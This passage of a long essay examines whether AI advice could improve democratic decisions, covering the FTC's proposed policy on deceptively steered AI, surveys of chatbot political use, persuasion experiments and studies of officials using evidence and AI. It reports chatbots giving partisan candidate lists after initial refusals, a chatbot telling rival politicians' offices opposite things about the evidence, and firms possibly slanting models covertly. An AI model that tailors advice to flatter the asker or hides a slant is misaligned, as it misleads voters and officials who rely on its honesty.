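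Shulman's remedy is to have people each camp already trusts help build and audit the models. A conservative voter would then rely on conservative auditors, much as parties send their own observers to vote counts. Those observers are useful because the parties want opposite results. Where the parties' interests coincide, such as on how strictly to limit donations to sitting politicians, both sets of auditors might accept a model that favored the parties. Shulman also sees a role for independent watchdogs, which have far less money than AI companies but no product to protect.

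### Who decides what counts as accurate

The US government has proposed using consumer protection law against companies that secretly slant their AI models. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive business practices, and on 1 July 2026 it released a draft on how the ban applies to AI. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) reports that the commissioners approved it 2–0. The FTC's official notice describes it as a policy statement about companies that market AI systems, so it interprets existing law rather than creating new law.

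The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) argues that a company may deceive consumers if it steers its system's output against their reasonable expectations, even if it is trying to obey a state law. The FTC's example of such a law is Colorado's recently revised Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, the statement also mentions public pressure over politically sensitive answers and the developer's own policy preferences as motives for steering output.

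According to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026), companies could avoid breaking the law by repeatedly, clearly and conspicuously disclosing that a system puts some other objective ahead of the truth and accuracy users expect.

A rule like this could help voters, who can't check models for themselves. If OpenAI secretly trained ChatGPT to recommend regulations that suited OpenAI, as in Shulman's example, the company would risk prosecution, but the FTC would have to prove what it had done. PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI’s Honesty Problem* points out that models already give different answers to the same question, and that the agency has no test for telling an honest mistake from a deliberate one. The FTC would need the same kind of audits as Shulman's rival groups, and would have the same difficulty finding well-hidden loyalties.

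People also disagree about whether correcting bias makes a model less accurate. NCLC's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, from a consumer law group, accuses the FTC of assuming that it does. If a tenant-screening tool predicts that 20% of applicants from one district will miss their rent and only 10% do, correcting the figure makes the tool both fairer and more accurate. But if 20% do miss it and a law requires the tool to report 10%, the law makes the tool less accurate, which supports the FTC's position. The dispute over Colorado may be partly out of date, because The New Republic reports that in May the state had already replaced its law's protections against discrimination with disclosure requirements.

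The strongest opposition is about who would judge accuracy. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, argues that the proposal would let the FTC decide which AI answers are accurate enough, violating the First Amendment's protection of free speech. It also says that the agency can't override state laws this way, and that such a vague rule would let officials improperly pressure developers. Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *Public Comment re*, share the FTC's concern about state laws but also object to federal regulators deciding what makes a model accurate.

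The proposal's origins give these critics some support. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that President Trump had ordered the FTC to say how Section 5 applies when state laws make developers alter their models' output. The New Republic adds that the statement mentions xAI only once, in a footnote on how companies advertise accuracy, despite reporters' findings about Grok. In Mint's *‘Everyone should be deeply suspicious’* (2026), the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, says the final policy should advance Trump's goal of American dominance in AI, and asks businesses and consumers for their experiences of "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends". A government that decided which ends were ideological could push every model in the same direction, and agreement between rival companies' models would then be very weak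 evidence that their advice was honest.

After the comment period closed on 31 July, PYMNTS reported that the FTC had not finalised the statement or said when it might. Even without a final statement, companies may change their models to avoid trouble, and repeated accusations of bias may lead people to distrust honest advice.

Asking the public to judge bias wouldn't settle whether the advice is honest, because an answer can seem neutral to most people and still be wrong. The New Republic describes a 2025 study in which more than 10,000 Americans rated AI answers to political questions. Even Democrats thought nearly every major model leaned left, and participants rated xAI's models the second most left-leaning of the eight companies' models. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that a small change to the instructions made many models seem more neutral and increased users' trust in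 them.

Hall, one of the researchers behind that study, argues in *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* that companies should let users explicitly choose a model's politics, instead of quietly adjusting the advice to each user. This would build on federal guidance for developers, which already allows partisan answers if the user asks for them or can easily see the slant. Many people would no doubt choose an advisor that agreed with them. But they would know which way it leaned, so they would have a better chance of correcting for it than the minister who heard 6.7% without knowing why.

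## Whether citizens would believe the advice and vote on it

Honest advice can change an election only if citizens ask for it, believe it and then vote differently. Experiments show that a short conversation with an AI can change beliefs substantially, at least for a while. There is much less evidence that it changes votes, and so far the people who would benefit most from the advice rarely ask for it.

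### Who asks AI about politics

Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February and found that 13% used chatbots to get news, while about four in ten used them to search for information. Worldwide, 10% of people use chatbots for news in a given week, up from 7% a year earlier, but only 1% call AI their main source, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026).

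Broader questions produce higher figures. Hall writes in *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* that one in five Americans in a survey he helped run ask ChatGPT about politics. The wording can matter even within a single survey. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, surveyed 2,499 British adults just after the 2024 general election. Only 9% named chatbots as a source of political information, but when asked what they used chatbots for, 13% of eligible voters reported looking into political issues.

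Fewer people ask a chatbot how to vote. Erikson (2026) reports in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly* that before Britain's local elections in May 2026, one in seven voters were open to doing this and nearly 5% already had. One in ten Dutch citizens planned to do so before their 2025 election. In March 2026, Brazil's electoral court banned chatbots from giving voting advice.

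Records of real conversations suggest that most political questions people ask AI have little to do with elections. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, used AI models to classify 4.30 million conversations from 2023 to 2025. Only 3.9% had any political content, even under a definition broad enough to include help with a government form. About 65% of the political messages asked for information or an explanation, and 9% expressed an opinion or made an argument. In the largest of the three datasets, 3.3% of conversations were political and 4.8% of those concerned elections and voting, or about one in 630 of all conversations. Government services came up almost four times as often as elections, so someone filling in a rebate form seems to be a more typical user than someone comparing candidates. These users had published their conversations or agreed to share them,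 so they don't represent all voters.

Some voters use chatbots much as Shulman imagines. In NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), a graphic designer in West Virginia spends hours going through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT. He usually votes Republican but not for Donald Trump's wing of the party, so he has more to work out than a loyal partisan would. Other voters told NPR they relied on chatbots for minor offices that get little news coverage. Voters have few other sources on those races, but chatbots also have less information to draw on.

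People who already follow politics use chatbots more. The Reuters Institute found that 18% of the keenest news readers use them for news each week, compared with 7% of people who get news once a day. Weekly use is 16% among people on the far left and 15% among those on the far right. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) found that 15% of 1,892 registered American voters polled in May 2026 were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. Only 9% of those who hadn't chosen a party for Congress were likely to do so, and they were also less likely to use the other sources in the poll.

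That is a problem for the argument from rational ignorance. Near-free advice was supposed to help people who didn't think politics was worth their time, but many of them seem unwilling to ask even a free question about it. If only 15% of voters consult a chatbot about candidates, reaching Shulman's 5% of switching voters would require a third of them to change sides because of what they learned.

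More people may get an AI answer without asking for one. In the same poll, 62% of voters planned to use Google Search, which often puts an AI summary above its results.

### Whether chatbots pull people towards the experts

If more people did ask, the philosopher Dan Williams thinks public opinion would move towards expert opinion. He argued this in *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*, a March 2026 essay that introduced the word "technocratising" to the debate, according to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026).

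According to the Ukrainian site Hvylya, Williams thinks social media helped populists mainly by showing voters opinions that editors and broadcasters had kept out, and by making it easier for people who shared those opinions to organise. He thinks viral fake news mattered less. Language models, by contrast, lean heavily towards what experts think, because companies compete to make them accurate. They may also persuade better than the experts do, because a chatbot can answer the exact doubt a person has about a vaccine, and keep answering without getting tired or making the person feel stupid.

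His argument builds on the journalist Dylan Matthews's distinction between media that bring people's pictures of reality together and media that drive them apart. In *Pro-social media*, Matthews expects convergence because the leading models learn from much the same text. Grok, Claude, GPT and Gemini will give similar answers to the same factual question, even if the person asking would have liked a different one.

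Williams doesn't expect a transformation. Most people pay little attention to politics, and he thinks bringing immigration policy closer to what voters want would do far more to reduce right-wing populism than any change in the media. In another Hvylya article, he also concedes that experts are often biased and wrong, and that if people get their opinions from similar models, the public might end up with too few different opinions.

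The best-known evidence for his view comes from Burn-Murdoch's *Financial Times* article *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, which used a large survey of Americans' political opinions to test the main chatbots. All of them steered conversations away from the extremes, Grok towards the centre-right and GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek towards the centre-left. Conspiracy theories about vaccines and rigged elections were more common among people who post on social media than in the population, but the chatbots almost never endorsed these theories.

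UnHerd (2026) points out that Burn-Murdoch had language models play the users in those conversations, then calculated each user's new opinion as 80% of the old one plus 20% of the chatbot's answer. A user at 10 on a ten-point scale who talks to a chatbot that answers at 6 would move to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2. This formula makes any user who is more extreme than the chatbot more moderate. The analysis is therefore useful evidence of where the chatbots stand, but it assumes that people move towards them.

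UnHerd also accuses Burn-Murdoch of ignoring sycophancy, but that criticism is less fair. Half of the simulated users told the chatbots their politics, and the chatbots still steered hardliners towards the middle.

The evidence on social media has a different weakness. People with radical opinions may enjoy posting more than others do, in which case the extremism of those who post is little evidence of how social media affects those who read it. A survey of chatbot users could mislead in the same way. Suppose that without chatbots, their users would score 6 out of 10 for extremism and everyone else would score 5. If chatbots lowered the users' score to 5.5, they would have made users more moderate, but the users would still look more extreme than everyone else. This is a real possibility, because people on the far left and far right use chatbots most for news.

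Researchers can avoid the problem by randomly assigning people to tools. Luettgau and colleagues had 1,147 British adults research topics such as immigration and climate change, some with a chatbot and the rest with an ordinary search engine. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by almost exactly the same amount. Their political opinions also shifted equally, becoming slightly more progressive. The chatbot users' only clear advantage was that they finished in about 18 minutes, compared with about 20 for the searchers.

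So the benefit came from looking things up, and the chatbot's only advantage was saving a little time. That doesn't refute Williams, who compares chatbots with social media, because nobody in the experiment spent those 20 minutes scrolling through posts. The models also date from 2024 and mostly couldn't search the web. But if chatbots mainly replace searching, they will change public opinion much less than if they replace social media.

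### How well AI corrects mistaken beliefs

Most people say they don't trust AI with politics. In the caucusai poll, 36% of voters thought candidates gave more accurate information about themselves than AI did, while 14% thought AI was more accurate. But the Reuters Institute found that 44% of people who use chatbots for news trust news from them, compared with 17% of non-users. Using chatbots may build trust, or people who already trust them may be more likely to use them.

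In experiments, chatbots change many people's minds. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who believed at least one of six claims that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply and quality of affordable housing, or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each participant exchanged three rounds of messages with ChatGPT, which had instructions to argue for the economists' view without inventing evidence. Among those who got no warning beforehand, agreement with the claim fell by an average of 1.20 points on a 0-to-4 scale, and 34.4% gave it up completely.

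These are close to the beliefs that Caplan thinks voters hold because they enjoy them. If a third of people give up such a belief after a few minutes of argument, many of them probably just hadn't heard the argument before.

Other participants first read that ChatGPT had learned from material that favoured the opposing party. The stronger version of this warning added accurate information about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Republicans read that he had once compared Trump to Hitler, and saw a photograph of him with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. Democrats read that he had donated a million dollars to Trump's inauguration, and saw a photograph of him with Trump. Agreement then fell by only 0.86 points, a correction 28% smaller, and 22.1% of participants gave up the claim.

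People who saw the warning wrote more to ChatGPT and argued harder with it, rather than ignoring it. The warning worked about equally well on both parties, and it also worked on people who had trusted AI beforehand. A milder message, that AI systems can be biased in general and aren't the final word, had no clear effect. A company can therefore admit that its model makes mistakes without losing much influence, but an opponent can noticeably reduce that influence by linking the model to the other party, without showing that any of its advice is wrong. The stronger warning also made participants less supportive of politicians using AI to gather information on policy, which would weaken the protection from blame that Shulman wants public advice to give officials.

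The warning may have reduced ChatGPT's effect by somewhat more than 28%. DiGiuseppe and Robison selected people who agreed with a claim, and some of them would have reported less agreement the second time even without a conversation. Every group talked to ChatGPT, so the experiment can't show how many. If 0.3 points of the fall would have happened anyway, ChatGPT's own effect was 0.90 points without the warning and 0.56 with it, a reduction of 38%. Even then, most of the correction remained after a warning that directly attacked its source.

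DiGiuseppe and Robison measured beliefs immediately after the conversation. Longer studies have had mixed results on whether the gains last. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had people discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with an AI that argued against it. Belief fell by about 20% on average and was still that much lower two months later. But in *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher report an experiment during California's 2024 referendums in which voters who had learned from a chatbot had no advantage in a quiz a week later.

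One study measured whether people still rejected a conspiracy theory, while the other tested whether California voters remembered details of a ballot measure. People can forget why they abandoned a conspiracy theory and still not go back to it. Forgetting details also matters less if voters can still consult the advisor on election day, whereas the California voters had to take the second quiz without it.

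The greater obstacle is getting people to talk to the AI at all. Simon points out in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* that researchers pay people to do this, and that outside such studies people avoid or dismiss information they don't like. Suppose only 15% of people with an economic misconception would raise it with a chatbot. If 34.4% of those who raised it gave it up, about 5% of everyone with the misconception would change their minds. With the partisan warning, about 3% would. Persuading more people to ask would help far more than removing the warning.

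### From better knowledge to different votes

In the California experiment, Ash and colleagues gave 1,463 people either the official voter guide or BallotBot, a chatbot that used the same guide to answer questions, and followed them through to the vote. The measures concerned the minimum wage, rent control, and penalties for theft and drug crimes. BallotBot users were 18% more accurate on questions that required reading further into the guide, and 10% faster. They were also about half as likely to be very confident in a wrong answer. When people could look into other measures, BallotBot users were 73% more likely to do so.

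BallotBot had no clear effect on whether or how people voted. The estimates were too imprecise to rule out a modest effect, and the comparison group had a good guide. Some voters who learned more may also have switched their votes in opposite directions, which would leave the totals unchanged.

Chatbots that campaign for a candidate change what people say about their vote. AEI describes an experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of an ordinary political advertisement. But a voter who moves from 20 to 24 still votes for Trump. If his supporters were spread evenly between 0 and 50, a shift of 3.9 points would take about 8% of them past 50. The true share is probably much smaller, since many partisans are far from the middle. This chatbot also argued for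 one candidate, which an honest advisor wouldn't do.

Older research on voter information is more useful here because it covers governments as well as voters. In *Press Coverage and Political Accountability* (2010), James Snyder and David Strömberg used the fact that American newspapers' sales areas often don't match congressional districts. A paper has much more reason to cover a representative if nearly all its readers live in that district than if they are scattered over five. This difference has little to do with how good the representatives are, so it comes close to a natural experiment. Less coverage left voters knowing less about their representatives and, as Ash and colleagues put it, weakened congressional oversight. These representatives also did less for their districts, which received less federal money.

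The Metaketa trials, reported by Thad Dunning and colleagues in *Voter Information Campaigns and Political Accountability* (2019), had a more discouraging result. Research teams designed seven randomised trials in six countries, including Benin, Brazil and Uganda, in which voters received information about politicians or their performance before an election. The teams agreed on how to combine the results before seeing any data. Overall, they found no evidence that such campaigns changed how people voted.

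Both findings can be right, because Snyder and Strömberg's effect doesn't require anyone to switch sides. Representatives attend hearings when they know the local paper will report their absence, so voters have nothing to punish. In the Metaketa trials, the information arrived shortly before the vote, when the politician's record was already fixed. Such a trial can measure whether voters react to a bad record, but not how many bad records the prospect of publicity would have prevented.

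Newspapers also repeat their stories, and politicians, donors and challengers read them too. A voter who gets a single leaflet doesn't know whether the neighbours have read it, and may doubt that one vote against a corrupt mayor would matter much. The countries also differ, and where a party trades jobs or cash for votes, a voter may have good reason to overlook a poor audit. Snyder and Strömberg didn't assign coverage at random, so some of the effect they found could come from other differences between districts, though their method makes that less likely.

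An AI advisor would be available to everybody all year, like a newspaper, but it would usually provide information only when asked. A newspaper puts news of a missed hearing in front of people who bought it for the football results. The Reuters Institute draws the same contrast between AI and social media, where people often come across news by accident. Politicians would therefore have less to fear from an advisor that nobody asks than from a delegate that tells every tenant how the councillor voted, or from journalists who use AI to read every council's minutes.

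A randomised trial in Benin may soon provide a closer test. *AI Chatbots as a Source of Political Information* (Eke, 2026) describes the trial, which gave university students a chatbot on WhatsApp around the April 2026 presidential election to find out whether it changed what they knew and how they voted. Students probably use chatbots more readily than most voters, so a null result among them would count against Shulman's argument.

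### Choosing an advisor that agrees

News enthusiasts and committed partisans now use chatbots the most for news. Shulman can imagine some people buying an AI that confirms their views, and these users probably include some such people.

Beyond the experiments on flattering chatbots, there are few good data on how people choose between AI systems. *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?*, a proposal for a six-month field experiment, points out that nobody has adequately tested the political effects over long periods of normal use. There is some sign that people choose chatbots along party lines, since Burn-Murdoch had to adjust for partisan differences in which ones people use. DiGiuseppe and Robison also found that Republicans who had seen no warning about bias were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party, and that warnings made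 people in both parties less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again. Accusations of bias may therefore lead some users to look for a friendlier system.

At present, citizens who wanted an advisor that agreed with them about everything wouldn't find one. If Burn-Murdoch is right, a hardline conservative who leaves ChatGPT for Grok will still get answers that are somewhat closer to the centre than their own views and that reject the claim that vaccines cause autism. This could change once more groups can afford to train a good model, because a party or church could then offer its own.

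Users can also get agreement without switching chatbots. For NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), reporters posed as a liberal, an independent and a conservative voter in New York and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five refused at first, but when the reporters said they were in a hurry and asked for a quick list, every chatbot except Gemini gave the liberal and the conservative the names of candidates who matched their politics.

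That isn't necessarily flattery. If someone who cares most about abortion rights asks which candidates support them, the question has a correct answer, and a good advisor should give it. It becomes flattery when the chatbot also says those candidates' housing plan will work, only because the voter wants it to work. Rafael Batista, who studies how AI affects people's view of the world, told NPR that a chatbot may pick out points that support the user's existing leaning, so that the user leaves more confident without having learned much.

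BallotBot had the opposite effect on confidence, probably because it could draw only on an official guide that gave both sides. In the British trials, telling a chatbot to support whatever users already believed made no difference to how much they learned, although flattery had some effect in the ranked-choice voting experiment. The British participants were checking specific claims, such as facts about immigration, which gives a chatbot less opportunity to flatter than a request for an opinion does.

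*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that AI will mostly reinforce people's existing political habits, and that most people will still consume little political news. If so, voters who care enough about politics to look for an advisor that agrees with them are mostly people who would not have changed their vote anyway. Those who might switch sides are more likely to take whatever answer appears at the top of a search page. For them, the honesty of the advisor that comes with their phone matters more than which others are on the market.

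## Whether politicians and officials act on better evidence

Shulman expects AI advice to influence leaders before it influences the public. That advice would improve government only if leaders act on what they learn from it. Researchers have already tested whether politicians act on evidence, without AI, by giving them the results of good studies and later checking what they did.

### Brazilian mayors and a reminder letter

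In late 2016, 1,818 newly elected and re-elected Brazilian mayors attended a convention in Brasília. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on raising local tax revenue. A presenter described trials in which letters reminding people to pay their taxes had led more of them to pay. In Peru, for instance, a simple reminder had raised compliance by 10%, and a reminder with a note that most people pay on time had raised it by 20%. The mayors took home a short printed summary.

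Interviewers phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later, without knowing which mayors had been invited. In the group without invitations, 31.7% of respondents said their municipality sent reminders. Attending the session raised that share by an estimated 10.3 percentage points, with an uncertainty range from about zero to 21 points. Estimates based on the mayors' answers were similar to those based on their finance staff's answers.

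So some of these governments weren't using a good policy because their leaders didn't know enough about it, which is evidence against the most sceptical view of advice. Mayors who couldn't run again seemed to respond about as much as the others, so mayors probably weren't acting only to get re-elected.

But if the mayors who attended were otherwise like the rest, about 58% of their municipalities still weren't sending reminders. The reminder letters were cheap, brought in money and upset hardly anyone, so most other policies would be harder to adopt. Only 37.9% of the invited mayors came to the session, so being invited raised adoption by about four percentage points on average. Giving mayors an AI advisor is more like inviting them to the session than getting them to attend, because they still have to consult it.

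The research on reminder letters was already public, and Hjort and colleagues ask what had kept the mayors from finding it. Perhaps few had time to look or knew such studies existed. A mayor with an AI advisor would only have to ask how to collect more tax. Hjort and colleagues also can't rule out that a plain recommendation would have worked as well as the evidence. If so, an advisor wouldn't need to teach mayors statistics, but mayors might follow a bad recommendation as readily as a good one.

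In a second experiment, 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their municipality. They had tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States, which they could trade for the findings of a real study. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36, and those who saw a result moved about a third of the way from their estimate towards it. They gave large studies more weight than small ones, though probably not as much more as they should have. About a quarter didn't change their estimates.

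### Cities that ignored their own trials

The Brazilian mayors heard about research done elsewhere, so they could reasonably doubt that it applied to them. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) covers 30 American cities that had run trials on their own residents. Between 2015 and 2019, they ran 73 trials with the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, which uses psychology to improve public services. Most tested a *nudge* (a small change meant to influence what people do) in a letter or email. One city sent some drivers its usual notice about an unpaid traffic fine and others a simpler version, then compared how many in each group paid.

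On average, the nudges raised the share of people who did what the city wanted from about 15% to 17%. City staff had helped design them, and any legal or political objections had been dealt with before the trials began. Lack of knowledge wasn't the problem either, since years later 14 of the 15 staff members who said they remembered a trial's result had it right.

Yet the cities kept using the nudge after only 27% of the trials. They adopted 30% of the nudges that clearly worked and 25% of those that seemed to make things worse. Adoption was higher for nudges with larger effects, but that difference could have been due to chance.

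It mattered far more whether the city had already been sending a similar letter or email before the trial. If it had, it kept the nudge in 14 of 21 cases, or 67%. If the trial had required a new letter, the city kept it in 6 of 52 cases, or 12%. In the other 46 cases, the city stopped writing to people rather than choosing a different wording. DellaVigna and colleagues call this *organisational inertia*. Staff who already sent a letter only had to change its text, but nobody had the job of sending a new one after the trial.

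The gap was similar for online messages, so postage doesn't explain it. It also appeared between trials in the same city, so it doesn't come from comparing well-run cities with badly run ones. Still, the cities didn't decide at random which trials would use an existing letter, and a city that had never written to people about a problem may have cared less about it.

DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that the cities got only a third of the improvement they could have had by adopting every effective nudge. City employees said attention from their leaders would help more than money, staff or training. They rated stronger evidence and simple reminders, both of which an AI advisor could easily provide, as least helpful.

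An advisor could still help by telling cities about this inertia. Academics and nudge specialists had expected adoption to be 11 percentage points higher when a nudge could go into an existing letter, but the actual difference was 55 points. A city that knew this could test its ideas in letters it already sends. Suppose 100 cities would benefit from a nudge and 40 of them know about it. If 27% of the cities that know about it adopt it, about 11 will use it. Telling the other 60 raises the number to 27. If all 100 could put it into an existing letter, and using existing letters really is what causes the higher adoption, the number would rise to 67.

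### Evidence that politicians would rather not believe

Tax reminders and notices about fines don't divide the parties much. Politicians handle evidence worse when it bears on something they disagree about, such as whether private companies should provide public services. In 2014, 954 Danish city councillors took part in survey experiments on this question. Some saw the numbers of satisfied and dissatisfied parents at two invented schools and had to say which school did better. Answering correctly required some arithmetic, which showed that 84% of parents were satisfied with one school and 75% with the other.

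When the schools were labelled A and B, about three-quarters of the councillors answered correctly, whatever their politics. When one was labelled public and the other private, many answered incorrectly if the right answer went against their views. Across this experiment and a similar one on road maintenance, 84% to 98% of the councillors whose views most strongly favoured the right answer chose it, compared with 38% to 61% of those whose views most strongly opposed it. In a third experiment, giving councillors more evidence did not reduce this gap and may have widened it.

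Making politicians explain themselves doesn't seem to help either. Christensen and Moynihan (2024) found that politicians who had to justify their evaluations relied more on their existing attitudes and less on the information they were given, which made mistakes more likely. This is a problem for Shulman's idea that public advice would discipline leaders. A minister who must explain in parliament why they overruled an AI advisor may put more effort into defending the decision than into reconsidering it.

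The Brazilian officials showed no such bias on average, perhaps because the programme for young children was less divisive, or because they received a single result and had no arithmetic to do. If the Danish councillors' politics affected their arithmetic, an honest advisor would remove much of the problem by giving them the answer, though they could still refuse to believe it. *All a-board* (2023), a study of more than 2,000 American education officials, reports that they changed their beliefs more when they got a clear explanation of how the research had been done. AI is good at that kind of explanation. But a sycophantic advisor might do the arithmetic correctly and then help a councillor find reasons to dismiss the result.

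### How ministers and officials use AI now

When the Trump administration announced tariffs in April 2025, some of the rates were so odd, including high ones on very poor countries that buy little from the United States, that outsiders worked backwards to find the formula behind them. Several chatbots gave the same formula when people asked how to fix trade deficits, though they warned that it was far too simple. AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on the social effects of algorithms, retells this story in its report *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* but says it can't be proved that officials got the formula from a chatbot. Officials could have come up with a simple formula themselves, or they and the chatbots could have taken it from the same source. Even if an official did ask a chatbot, the president may have chosen high tariffs first and looked for a formula afterwards.

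There is better evidence that ministers use chatbots to think. Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, told *Die Zeit* that he often spends one or two hours a day with AI, mainly Anthropic's Claude. He gives it loose thoughts, asks it to structure them and add two or three ideas, then reflects on the result and tries again, usually four or five times. But when AlgorithmWatch requested his prompts under freedom of information law, the ministry replied that he hadn't used chatbots in his role as minister. AlgorithmWatch finds it hard to see how a digital minister's daily thinking could fall outside that role. The research ministry gave a similar answer about its minister.

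In Britain, *New Scientist* requested and obtained the ChatGPT prompts of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. The seven prompts were fairly ordinary. He asked which podcasts he should appear on, why small and medium-sized British businesses were slow to adopt AI, and what "digital inclusion" meant. The government rejected later requests for more prompts as "vexatious".

If an AI warned a minister about an epidemic in a private chat, the minister could ignore the warning and later say that nobody had seen the danger coming.

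Civil servants have taken up AI quickly. The British government built its own chatbot, Redbox, which could summarise documents and turn information into a note for the cabinet. In summer 2025 it had more than 6,000 users, who sent about 30,000 messages a week, or about five each. By October the government was closing it, partly because Microsoft had made its Copilot chatbot free to many departments. Officials could keep using AI, but with more dependence on outside suppliers. The Ministry of Justice also arranged for 2,500 civil servants to get ChatGPT. France has kept its own tool, a secure chatbot that helps public servants across the government write, summarise and find information, according to the OECD's *The Interministerial AI Assistant* (2026).

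Hosford (2026), in *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions*, reports that Irish civil servants may use certain AI tools, but not to generate replies to members of parliament or journalists. A rule like this keeps a person responsible for what the government says, but it would do little to limit AI's influence on government policy.

Legislatures use AI too. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, report that by the end of 2024, 20% of staff in American state legislatures said they used it and another 40% were considering it. The French government has built a model to help parliament deal with amendments, and the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, passed a law written entirely by AI in 2023. Schneier and Sanders would rather legislators drafted bills with a trustworthy AI under their own control than with a company's lobbyists.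 They warn that if party leaders or interest groups decide what the AI writes, legislators will have handed over their power.

### When the answer depends on who asks

AlgorithmWatch also tested how a chatbot would advise politicians from rival parties. In the prompt, an imaginary policy analyst preparing for a parliamentary hearing on AI regulation had received emails from the offices of Saskia Esken, a centre-left politician, and Friedrich Merz, the centre-right chancellor. Both offices said they wanted to be "evidence-based" and asked what the evidence most strongly supported. The chatbot told Esken's office that the evidence favoured strong regulation, and told Merz's office that the evidence favoured caution about sweeping rules. The chatbot expressed "medium confidence" in both answers.

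If this happened before a real hearing, each side would arrive believing that a neutral analysis had backed it. But the test doesn't show that the politician's name caused the reversal, because the emails also stated different views. Esken's office said it supported strong regulation and worried about big companies entrenching their power, while Merz's said it worried about the burden on business. The prompt also told the chatbot to be as helpful as possible to each recipient. A cleaner test would send each email under both names. If the answer changed with the name, the chatbot would be tailoring it to the politician's party, and if it changed with the stated worry, the chatbot would be agreeing with what the user had written.

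AlgorithmWatch describes its tests as small and preliminary. It had to guess what officials ask because few real prompts are public. In other cases a similar change made no difference, or the chatbot pointed out that the prompt was asking it to support a particular view. The result is therefore a warning about what can happen, but it doesn't measure how often it happens.

Another test changed only the source of an argument for nuclear power. When the argument came from an economic institute at a Swiss university, a model rated its strength at 0.78 out of 1. When it came from the Swiss Energy Foundation, which campaigns against nuclear power, the rating fell to 0.58, because the model judged it implausible that the foundation would say this. An implausible source is a good reason to check the quotation, but it doesn't weaken the argument. Many people would be more impressed by an argument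 for nuclear power if it had convinced an opponent.

In *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, AlgorithmWatch's later guidelines, Helming and Marsh tell officials to run such swaps themselves. In their example, a chatbot recommends charging drivers when an official asks for the best way to reduce traffic, but more public transport when the official mentions commuters on low incomes. Both answers are defensible, but an official who asks only once may not notice that "best" means "most efficient" in the first. Helming and Marsh also want one named person to be responsible for how a team uses the chatbot, and a record of which suggestions that person accepted or challenged. AI makes the extra questions almost free, but someone still has to read the answers and decide which aim the minister cares about.

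A chatbot may also lack information about a country. In *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, Lucău (2026) compared the reasoning of commercial models with the official justifications for Romanian bills. He concluded that the main risk to legislators was gaps in the models' information about the local context, which depend on what the training data cover, rather than a stable ideological bias. Better models and access to the relevant documents should help, but a legislator would still have to make sure the model had the right documents.

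### What happened when staff got AI help

Officials who like an AI tool don't necessarily work better with it. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested one with eight Colorado officials who decide unemployment benefit claims. When a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended, these officials send them further questions. The tool suggested topics and drafted questions, which the officials could edit. The officials worked on past claims, sometimes with the tool and sometimes without it.

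All eight officials called the tool useful. But across 788 sets of questions, it saved an average of four seconds per set, which could easily have been chance, and reviewers who didn't know how each set had been written showed no clear preference for those written with AI. In complicated cases, the officials saved time on drafting but spent it correcting the draft. Two officials said the tool often suggested topics they would have missed. Their questions were worse than their colleagues' without the tool but just as good with it. Cheap advice may therefore help most where staff are inexperienced, though two people are very weak evidence.

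The reviewers also compared the questions officials wrote without AI during the trial with those Colorado had originally sent. They preferred the trial versions 56% of the time and the originals 26%. The officials in the trial may have been unusually skilled or tried harder because they were in a study. They also had no backlog, and the interface put all the relevant information in one place. If these conditions explain the difference, the staff already knew how to ask good questions but usually lacked the time.

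This trial measured the quality of the questions, not whether the right people got benefits. A trial in Los Angeles came closer to measuring decisions, although the participants worked for charities rather than the government. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers 45 difficult questions about who qualifies for food stamps in California. One group answered alone. The others saw suggestions labelled as a chatbot's. The researchers had written these into the test in advance to control how many were right.

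Caseworkers without chatbot suggestions got 49% of the answers right. Those whose chatbot was right at least 96% of the time got about 76%, though they would have scored at least 96% by copying every suggestion. On hard questions, caseworkers scored 22% alone and 65% with a chatbot that was always right. On easy questions that most of them could answer alone, a wrong suggestion reduced their accuracy by two-thirds.

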